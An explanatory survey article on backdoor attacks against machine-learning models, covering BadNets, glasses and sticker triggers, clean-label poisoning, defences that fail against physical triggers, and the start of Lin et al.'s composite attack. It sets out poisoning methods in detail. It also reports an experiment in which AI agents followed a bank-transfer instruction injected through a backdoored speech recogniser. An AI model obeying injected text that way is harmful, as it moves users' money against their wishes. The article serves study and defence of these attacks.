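# Backdoor attacks on machine learning models: hidden triggers, the logic-bomb comparison, and Lin et al. (2020)

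## What a backdoor in a trained model is

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine learning model. On ordinary inputs, the model gives the answers its owner expects. When an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read signs as well as any other classifier, except that it labels every stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. Many papers use the word "trojan" for the same thing. A backdoor resembles a logic bomb, which is code hidden in ordinary software that does harm once a set condition is met. Both stay inactive during normal use, but a programmer can read a logic bomb's code, while a backdoor is stored in the model's numerical values, which nobody can read in that way.

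The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains an official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a backdoor pattern as a change to an input that triggers behaviour an adversary has specified. A backdoor poisoning attack makes a model respond to such a pattern. The entry for "trojan" adds that the trigger must be rare in the model's normal environment, because a common one would harm ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

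### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a grid of numbers, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. It computes a probability for each label through a long series of arithmetic steps, then picks the most probable label. The results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the model's answers.

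Training needs a set of examples that somebody has already labelled correctly. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that is small if the model gave the right label a high probability and large if it did not. With the common choice, cross-entropy, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over the whole set. The program uses a loss rather than the number of wrong answers because that number is not differentiable, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning*. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number unchanged, so the program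 cannot tell which way to move the weight.

Nobody specifies what a stop sign looks like during training, so the model can learn any pattern in the examples that lowers the loss, whether or not the developer intended it. If all the training photographs of stop signs came from one camera with a scratched lens, the scratch would be as useful a cue as the red octagon. A backdoor attacker deliberately adds a pattern like this to the training examples.

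Developers check a trained model on test examples that they kept out of training. A score of 96% on 10,000 test images is good evidence that the model will get about 96% of further images from the same source right, but it is almost no evidence about kinds of images that the test set lacks. Two models can agree on all 10,000 images and disagree on every image with a yellow square in the corner, and no statistic computed from the 10,000 will distinguish them. If one ordinary image in 100,000 contained such a square, a test set of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if the test set did contain one, a single odd answer would be easy to miss among about 400 ordinary mistakes.

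### The formal definition

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for its correct label. Let t be the trigger-insertion function, which takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger added, and let y∗ be the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The model has a backdoor if two things hold together:

f(x) = y, for ordinary inputs x

f(t(x)) = y∗, for those inputs with the trigger added

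*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this definition. If x is a photograph of a stop sign, t(x) could be the same photograph with a small patch in one corner, and y∗ could be "speed limit". Neither line of the definition holds exactly in practice, since no classifier is right every time. An attacker may also want a different wrong answer for each class, in which case y∗ depends on y.

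Often, but not always, somebody alters the input at the moment of use, as the notation suggests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) define a backdoor more broadly in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Their backdoored model performs either its proper task or the attacker's, depending on whether the input contains some feature. That feature can occur in unaltered inputs. For example, one of their backdoors makes a model classify every review that contains a certain name as positive. In the composite attack of Junyu Lin and colleagues (2020), the trigger is a combination of ordinary features.

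A person's voice can also be the trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models to replace the transcript whenever one particular person was speaking. OpenAI's Whisper-medium did this for 90.2% of that speaker's recordings and in 1.7% of cases for other speakers, while Nvidia's Parakeet did it for 97.0% and 0%. Here t(x) can only mean "the same words in the target's voice", and the attacker never alters the audio after the model goes into use. This attack is an exception to the NIST taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

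A naturally occurring trigger still has to be uncommon. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that the main task and the attacker's task have different correct answers on inputs with the trigger, so a model can be accurate on both tasks only if those inputs are a small fraction of all inputs.

### Training for two tasks at once

To produce a model that meets both conditions, the attacker needs training to lower two losses together. With ℓ for the loss on a single example, the objective is:

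total loss = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples + λ × average of ℓ(f(t(x)), y∗) over triggered examples

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the target label on inputs with the trigger. Li and colleagues' version adds a third term that penalizes poisoned examples a person or program could spot.

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to somebody else's data cannot set this formula as the training objective. The victim's ordinary training has the same effect, because the average loss over a mixed dataset is already the sum of a clean part and a triggered part. Li and colleagues show that λ then equals the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 500 poisoned examples in a training set of 50,000, λ is about 0.01. Such a small weight can be enough because the clean examples do not contain the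 trigger, so nothing in them counters the link between trigger and target label, while all 500 poisoned examples reinforce it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that if the coefficients balancing the two tasks are badly chosen, the model fails to learn either the backdoor or its main task.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures measure the result of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, that means giving the target label. It makes sense to leave out inputs whose correct label is already the target. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also recommend reporting how much the attack changes clean accuracy.

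The counts in this example are invented. A tester has 10,000 ordinary photographs of road signs. The tester also adds the trigger to 1,000 photographs of stop signs. The target label is "speed limit".

| Invented counts | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs labelled correctly, of 10,000 | 9,620 | 9,590 |
| Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit", of 1,000 | 4 | 970 |

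The backdoored model has a clean accuracy of 95.9% and an attack success rate of 97.0%. Both can be high because they are measured on different photographs. The attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and two clean models that started training from different random weights could easily differ by as much. A buyer would normally have only the backdoored model and ordinary photographs, and so would measure 95.9% accuracy without a clean model to compare it with.

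Real clean models also make errors like the four misclassified stop signs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a 2026 paper on auditing training labels, reports how often models trained on entirely correct labels misclassified triggered images as the target label through ordinary error. The rate was 0.1% for trucks with "deer" as the target. It was 6.1% for dogs with "cat" as the target, because a clean model already confuses dogs with cats. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be strong evidence of a backdoor for the truck images, but no evidence of one for the dog images.

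A backdoored model can seem almost unchanged on some ordinary inputs and clearly worse on others, so the result depends on which inputs the tester picks. When Krčo and colleagues put their voice backdoor into Whisper-medium, the share of words it got wrong rose from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings also used in training. On FLEURS, a speech benchmark kept out of training, it rose from 6.69% to 13.24%.

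### How backdoors differ from other attacks

The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a test input modified so that a model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. The attacker leaves the trained model unchanged, looks for a pattern that it already associates with the wrong label, and adds that pattern to the input. A backdoor attacker instead creates the association during training.

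Backdoors most closely resemble adversarial examples in the case of universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool an unmodified model on almost any input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede that a simple patch backdoor is a weaker attack than these perturbations, because it has the same effect but requires the attacker to change the model as well as the input. However, a backdoor gives the attacker more choice. The trigger can be a single pixel or something that occurs naturally, and it can switch the model to a different task. An adversarial perturbation can also switch the model's task, but the one they cite covers almost 90% of the image.

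In the NIST taxonomy, poisoning is any attack on the training stage, and many such attacks use no trigger. Availability poisoning makes a model worse for everyone. In an early case, attackers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail as spam. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks reduce performance so much that they usually show up in standard measures like accuracy. Backdoor poisoning barely changes those measures. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes the same point about large language models, where typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand, and it has no trigger that would extend the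 effect to other inputs.

A backdoor is part of a model's weights, so it is present in every product built on the model. Prompt injection, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model may follow it. Deleting that text ends the attack.

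A backdoor and a prompt injection can work in sequence. In one experiment, Krčo and colleagues backdoored a speech recogniser so that it added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to its transcripts of everything one speaker said. They passed the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. The agents had no backdoor themselves and were following the instruction that the speech recogniser had injected.

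### Three kinds of attacker access

An attacker's options depend on which part of building the model the victim has left to outsiders. Li and colleagues describe three cases, in which the victim uses someone else's data, training service or finished model.

Adding training data requires the least access. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defines an attacker who puts a few poisoned examples into the training set and has no direct access to the learning system. The victim still runs the training and can remove the poisoned examples if they find them. A careful person could notice a photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit", so some attackers leave the labels correct and alter only the pictures. This typically takes more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but both methods can work with a small number. *Trojans in Artificial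 Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, cites successful attacks with as little as 0.005% of the data poisoned, or five examples in 100,000.

An attacker who runs the whole training has more freedom. A company without enough hardware may send its data and model design to a cloud service. A dishonest service can add poisoned examples, choose λ, and check clean accuracy and attack success rate before it delivers the model. It cannot change the model design, because the company would notice. Inspecting the data doesn't help the company, because its own copy is clean. It can only examine the finished model or train it further on trusted examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied a narrower version of this access, in which the attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss but sees neither the data nor the resulting model.

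An attacker who supplies a ready-made model controls everything up to delivery. The user decides what happens to inputs before they reach the model and can retrain it if the weights are included, but not if the model is available only through an online interface. In the survey of practitioners behind *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, meaning that they train them further for their own purpose, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. A supplier who holds the weights can also edit them directly, without training, and *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether general-purpose language models can write such edits from plain-language instructions.

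A dishonest training service or model supplier can also carry out an attack that needs only poisoned data, since both can poison data. To defend against backdoors, a developer who trained a model in-house can use any check that works on a finished model and can also clean the training set, which someone who downloaded the model does not have.

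## BadNets and physical triggers: patches, stickers and glasses

The earliest backdoor attacks on neural networks used small marks on images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stamped these marks on images of handwritten digits and road signs. They called a backdoored network a BadNet, and later papers use "BadNets" as the name of the attack.

### The outsourced-training scenario

In *BadNets*, the attacker is a dishonest training service. A company sends it training data and a network design (the number, size and type of layers), and the service returns the weights. The company then tests the network on examples it withheld from the service, and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches a level set in advance.

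If the attacker could change the network's design, the attack would be easy, because they could add a small network that detects the trigger and overrides the main network's output. Gu and colleagues asked whether training could instead make a network designed only for the main task detect the trigger as well.

They copied some of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave the copies the target label, and trained the network on the enlarged set.

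A made-up example with two labels shows why this ties the trigger to the target label. Partway through training, a network gives a picture of a stop sign a score of 6 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", which the standard formula converts to a 99.3% probability of "stop". If the picture is clean and labeled "stop", its loss is about 0.007. If a copy with a yellow square gets the same scores but is labeled "speed limit", its loss is about 5. With cross-entropy, each example pushes on a score in proportion to the gap between the network's probability and the correct probability according to its label. That gap is 0.993 for the poisoned copy and 0.007 for the clean picture, so the copy pushes about 150 times as hard.

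Weakening the link between red octagons and "stop" would lower the loss on the poisoned copy but raise it on every clean stop sign. Adding a link between yellow squares and "speed limit" also lowers the loss on the copy, and it leaves the scores of clean pictures unchanged because none of them contains a yellow square. Once the square adds 10 points to the "speed limit" score, the copy scores 11 for "speed limit" and 6 for "stop", which gives the target label a probability of 99.3%.

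Mislabelled examples affect what a model learns so strongly that an attacker needs few of them. Gu and colleagues did not look for the minimum number, since their attacker controls the whole training set. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and found that about 75 poisoned examples among 50,000 were enough.

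### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their clean network classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. Their triggers included a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every ordinary image, so neither trigger appears by accident.

They tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits, for example training a network to read a 7 with the bright pixel as a 2. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and each network failed to give the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, call this kind of attack a partial backdoor, because the trigger works on only one class of input. They note that it can escape defences that rely on a trigger working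 on every class.

In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. It gave that wrong answer for 99.4% of triggered digits, and its error rate on clean ones was 0.48%, slightly below the clean network's 0.50%. Gu and colleagues also found that some filters in the networks' first layer, small pattern detectors applied across the whole image, responded specifically to the trigger.

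MNIST is an easy setting for an attacker because each image has a centred digit on a plain background, with an empty corner for the trigger. The road-sign experiment was more realistic. It used 8,612 photographs of US signs and a network that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them into the image files and scaled each one in proportion to the sign.

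| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' average accuracy as comparable to the clean network's, which is true for the square and flower triggers. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more than the averages show, by up to 12 percentage points with the bomb trigger. A company that knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have suspected that network.

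They also trained a network to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square. Its accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. The clean network got 82.0% of the same pictures right, compared with 90.0% without the square, so covering part of the sign lowered accuracy slightly even without a backdoor.

To test the attack in the physical world, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph of one sign, so the result shows that the attack can work on a real object, but not how often it would.

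### Retraining for another task

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive fine-tuning by retraining their US network to classify Swedish road signs. They followed common practice, keeping the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retraining the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

The Swedish network sorts signs into five new categories, so the attacker's original target label no longer exists. The trigger still lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6%, a drop of about 13 percentage points. In a Swedish network made from the clean US network, the trigger lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

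The backdoor carried over in the layers that the user kept. In the last convolutional layer of the US network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded in the Swedish network. An attacker can amplify these neurons before releasing the network. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into them by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and to 68.3% on clean ones. With a factor of 100, the figures were 30.8% and 59.4%. The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy after retraining, which fits the network with a factor of 20 better than the unamplified one. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the user had retrained every layer.

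A tampered network could easily have reached users in 2017. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which had 39 models and was then the most popular source of ready-made networks. They found 22 linked model pages without a checksum, a short code computed from a file that lets users detect changes to it. For one well-known network, the published checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 user comments on that network mentioned the mismatch.

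### Five photographs and a pair of glasses

Xinyun Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker can only add data, and knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set. Their example is an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-recognition system at a door to mistake them for a colleague with more access. The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people from YouTube videos.

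Their smallest attack needed five poisoned examples. They took one photograph of a person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled the copies with someone else's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network gave that name to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies of it. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network.

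The attack used only five poisoned images in 600,000, but the test images were near-duplicates of the training images. The network therefore only had to memorise one picture, and the attack might not work with a fresh photograph of the same person. The five copies would also be easier to spot than the total suggests. The average person in the collection has about 470 images, so someone who looked through the target's images would find that about one in a hundred showed a stranger.

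A pattern that works on anyone's face is more useful to an attacker but needs more poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labeled them all with the target's name. The network then gave that name to about 90% of other faces with the same glasses, while different glasses never triggered the backdoor.

The attacker can also make the glasses faint in the training images and wear fully visible ones later. Chen and colleagues blended 20% of each glasses pixel with 80% of the face pixel beneath it, which makes the glasses hard for a person to notice. With purple sunglasses, 57 such examples still gave a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, 57 examples gave only 7.25%, and the attack needed about ten times as many to work as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of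 the area around the eyes. That fits the results of *SoK*, in which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and found that trigger size matters more than the share of poisoned data.

To test the attack with real glasses instead of edited images, the researchers photographed five friends from five angles, first in black sunglasses and then in red-framed reading glasses. For each friend tested, they trained the network on 20 photographs of the other four and a varying number of edited images. They report that the attack needed both the photographs and the edited images. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed on all five photographs of two of the friends. For the other three, it failed on some photographs even with 200 examples. The reading glasses worked less well, although the attack succeeded on at least one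 of the five photographs of each person once the training set held 80 poisoned examples. These figures are rough because there were only five test photographs per person and pair, so each success or failure changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also tested simple defences. Counting the images under each name did not help, because the counts were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed no poisoned examples. A network whose earlier layers were trained on clean data resisted some triggers better, and purple sunglasses then needed 230 poisoned examples to pass a 90% attack success rate. But a pattern of random dots mixed into the whole image needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

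### Why a trigger can fail before a camera

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, give a reason why real objects are harder to use as triggers than edits to image files. Most earlier attacks used what they call a static trigger, which has the same appearance and position in every training and test image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, using a small black and grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in that exact spot, but dropped below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. The networks had not been trained to respond to the square anywhere else.

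Darkening the square also made it much less effective, but a brighter square worked as well as the original.

A physical trigger looks different from one photo to the next. A sticker takes up more of the picture when the camera is close, moves across the frame when the camera turns, and looks darker in the shade. The attacker has little control over these changes, so a trigger that always works in digitally edited images can fail most of the time when it is photographed.

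A defender can exploit the same weakness by making a simple change to each test image before passing it to the network. When Li, Zhai and colleagues mirrored the images, the patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 1.1% in one type of network, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Shrinking the images by four pixels and filling the edge with black cut the success rate to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy further, to 87.6%.

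An attacker can counter this by varying the trigger during training. When Li, Zhai and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images before training on them, the attack success rate returned to 100% despite both defences. They then printed some test images with the trigger and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained with the variations labelled every photograph shown in the paper "deer", the target label, while the network trained with a static trigger labelled them correctly. They don't report a success rate over a larger number of photographs, and they varied the trigger's position and size but not the lighting.

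Tsipras and colleagues had run into the same problem in a different way. Developers often crop and mirror training images at random to get more use out of them, and this made a trigger in one corner almost useless. The researchers solved this by putting a copy in each of the four corners, so that mirroring left the pattern unchanged and cropping could not remove every copy.

This probably also explains why the Post-it note worked on a real stop sign. The signs in Gu and colleagues' photographs already varied in position, size and angle, and the pasted squares changed position and size with them, so the trigger was static only relative to the sign.

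### Objects worn by volunteers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test with real objects in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, without a trigger and with each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, a strip of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They collected 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with an object.

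The attacker in this study can add mislabelled photographs but does not control training. Wenger and colleagues took three existing face-recognition networks and retrained their last layers to recognise the ten volunteers. Poisoned examples made up a quarter of the training set, a far larger share than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the set was small, with about 140 poisoned photographs and some 430 clean ones. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over all ten choices of target.

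| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Clean networks score 10% on the same measure, presumably because one photograph in ten shows the target person anyway. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. This is true of the sunglasses, which left it at 99% or 100% in all three networks, but less true of the dot stickers, which lowered it to 90% in both ResNet50 and DenseNet.

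Earrings were the only trigger that clearly failed. Even the 85% success rate in DenseNet came with a fall in clean accuracy to 63%, which any buyer would notice. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the network's decision and found that they lay almost entirely on the face, while earrings hang beside it. Size doesn't explain the failure, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

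To check this explanation, they edited the photographs so that the same objects appeared on or off the face. In VGG16, earrings had a success rate of 99% on the face and 69% off it. The rate for the bandana fell from 98% to 72% when it was moved off the face, and the rate for sunglasses fell from 99% to 81%. An attacker therefore has to choose an object that sits where the network already gets its information, which still leaves plenty of choice for face recognition.

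Further tests made the attack look more practical. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop the sunglasses and bandana from triggering the backdoor, even when it lowered the network's accuracy on clean photographs. The attacker also didn't need to photograph people wearing the trigger objects, because networks trained on faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to the real items about as well as to the edited ones.

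Wenger and colleagues also limited the attacker to 10 of the 75 people in a larger dataset. The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the dots' success rate fell to 85% and the white tape's to 68%.

The four defences tested had all worked against digital patches but did badly against these physical triggers. Neural Cleanse, a scanner that looks for small patches, flagged 60% of the networks with the dot trigger, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with other triggers. Spectral Signatures, which looks for training examples that are statistical outliers in the network's internal activity, found a little over 40% of the poisoned photographs. Removing those photographs and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

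Activation Clustering also examines internal activity, on the assumption that triggered and clean images activate different neurons. It missed many poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged between 58% and 74% of clean ones. Wenger and colleagues found that both kinds of photograph activated largely the same neurons. They suggest this is because clean training photographs already contain features like those of everyday objects. The remaining defence, STRIP, mixes each incoming image with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. Bright digital patches remain visible in the mixture, but a bandana mostly disappears. For each object tested, STRIP caught an average of no more than 41% of triggered images.

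### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Tsipras and colleagues tested how easily someone could find poisoned examples by their wrong labels. They hid 100 mislabelled images with a trigger among 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, with plainly wrong labels. A person could look through 300 images in a few minutes, notice the same pattern in several of them, and search for the rest.

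Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had used correctly labelled images to change a network's answer for one chosen test image, without a trigger. Tsipras and colleagues wanted a trigger that would work on any image. Suppose the target label is "bird". Simply stamping the trigger on pictures of birds hardly works, because the network can already classify them from the bird's own features, and learning the trigger adds almost nothing. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned this way, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. So they first altered each bird picture slightly, so that a separately trained classifier misclassified it but a person would still see a bird, and then added the trigger. The bird's own features were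 now a poor guide to the label, and training relied on the trigger instead. With 75 such pictures, or 1.5% of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for half of the classes.

### Physical triggers in recent research

These papers are six to nine years old, and researchers have since moved on to other systems and objects. The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues confirms the early finding that physical triggers can be highly effective but depend on placement, viewing angle and image quality. It adds that later attackers made triggers more robust by training with different trigger sizes and simulated physical noise. It also describes a trade-off, since rough handling of the image tends to destroy fainter triggers more easily. Some researchers add nothing to the pictures and instead search large existing image collections for everyday objects that could serve as triggers.

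Much of the newer work concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. According to the short history in *CIS-BA* (2025), researchers have used a T-shirt and even an object's angle of rotation as triggers for detectors. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug. Its training images show the mug at many positions and sizes and, extending the remedy of Li, Zhai and colleagues, from several viewpoints. *FIGhost* (2025) points out that an attacker who uses a sticker or a traffic cone cannot choose when the backdoor activates, because the object affects every vehicle that passes. Other researchers have addressed this by projecting laser points from a distance, and *FIGhost* proposes fluorescent ink.

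*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, draws attention to visual encoders, the ready-made networks that turn images into numbers for other models to use. One compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to every system built on it. Gu and colleagues' Swedish network was an early and much weaker case of this.

In experiments, backdoor attacks have succeeded much less often on real robots than on face recognition. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Its own backdoor made the arm carry out the attacker's sequence of actions in 50% of trials on average, less often than in simulation. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, which the attacker wanted the arm to put on a white plate instead of doing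 its task. The training data for each of four tasks contained 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With the cup present, the arm carried out the attacker's action in 46 of 80 trials and failed its proper task in 72. The 46 completed actions are stronger evidence that the backdoor worked than the 72 failures, because the arm also failed 32 of 80 trials without the cup, whereas an arm without the backdoor would be unlikely to put the extra cup on the plate by accident.

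Tests of defences have not kept up with these attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, the small-image datasets used in the early attacks. Most tested only simple visible patches with wrong labels, and few tried clean-label poisoning. Abad, Krček and colleagues also tested some of the defences under harder conditions, and many performed much worse than originally reported.

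For face recognition, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) points out that existing trigger-inversion methods can find only small patches or faint noise spread over the whole image. An attacker who needs to walk past a camera would choose sunglasses or a hat. A defender could paste every object from a large collection onto clean photographs, at many positions and sizes, and see which ones change the network's answer. The paper calls this the naive solution and proposes its own search for wearable triggers. It also applies the search to the harder case in which only a combination of objects activates the backdoor. Junyu Lin and colleagues had already tried this kind of trigger in 2020 with photographs of people and umbrellas.

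## Lin et al. (2020): training a model to react to a combination

In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) set out to make a trigger from features that a model already recognises. They had three objections to the patches used in earlier attacks.

One complaint was that most patches have no meaning and always look the same. An attacker can use a meaningful picture instead, but it is still fixed. If the patch is a frontal photograph of someone's face, the backdoor may not react when the same person appears from the side. Lin and colleagues add that many attempts to use meaningful patches had failed, and cite Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. This seems too harsh, since Gu and colleagues' flower and Chen and colleagues' purple sunglasses usually worked. *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, by Wenger, Bhattacharjee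 and colleagues (2022), weakens the complaint further. They searched public photo collections for everyday objects that often appear beside other things, as jeans do with skateboards and guitars. They could train a backdoor just by mislabelling such photographs, without editing them.

Patches are also unrelated to the model's task. If a yellow square causes a model to misclassify a road sign, a person who looks at the picture can quickly see which part caused the error. But attackers had a reason to avoid more natural triggers. Suppose the trigger for a face-recognition model were the face of person A, whom the model should also recognise. The poisoned examples would train the model to label A's face as C, which would conflict with A's correctly labelled photographs and make the model less accurate on A.

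Finally, Lin et al. objected that a patch becomes an exceptionally strong feature of the target label, because the model learns to give it more weight than everything else in the picture. Scanners exploit this. Neural Cleanse searches for the patch itself, and ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) searches for individual neurons that can change the label of almost any input.

### Two people recognised as a third

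In the composite attack, the trigger is two ordinary classes appearing together. The backdoored model still recognises persons A and B separately, but when both are in the picture it gives the name of a third person, C. Any pictures of A and B should work, so if the model controlled a door, A and B could enter together as C. In Lin and colleagues' main example, A is Aaron Eckhart, B is Lopez Obrador and C is Casy Preslar, all from the YouTube collection that Chen and colleagues also used.

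Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to text and to object detection. One of their models classifies any news text that combines world news with sport as "business", and no single word acts as the trigger. Another outputs "traffic light" when an image shows a person holding an umbrella overhead.

A combination avoids the conflict over A's face, because A's ordinary photographs keep their correct label. Hardly any ordinary training picture shows both people, so few correct labels contradict the attacker's. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, class the composite attack as a semantic backdoor, meaning one that reacts to natural but unusual inputs. Earlier triggers of this kind included green cars and cars with racing stripes. An umbrella held overhead is a less unusual trigger, so that backdoor could activate on any rainy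 street with no attacker nearby.

### High scores for both classes

A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Lin and colleagues based their attack on the observation that when an input contains features of several classes, all of those classes get high logits, even though the model reports only one of them.

In an invented example with three labels, a picture of A and B together might get a logit of 8 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.07%. The model outputs "A", but B's features also produce a high score. The attacker can therefore rely on features the model already detects, and only has to train it to output "C" when the signals for A and B are both strong.

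Two studies of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, support the observation. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to identify the objects in 10,000 of its pictures, and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two classes. Models gave the official label about 10 percentage points less often for these pictures than for the rest. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture, so many of the apparent errors were correct names for something else in it.

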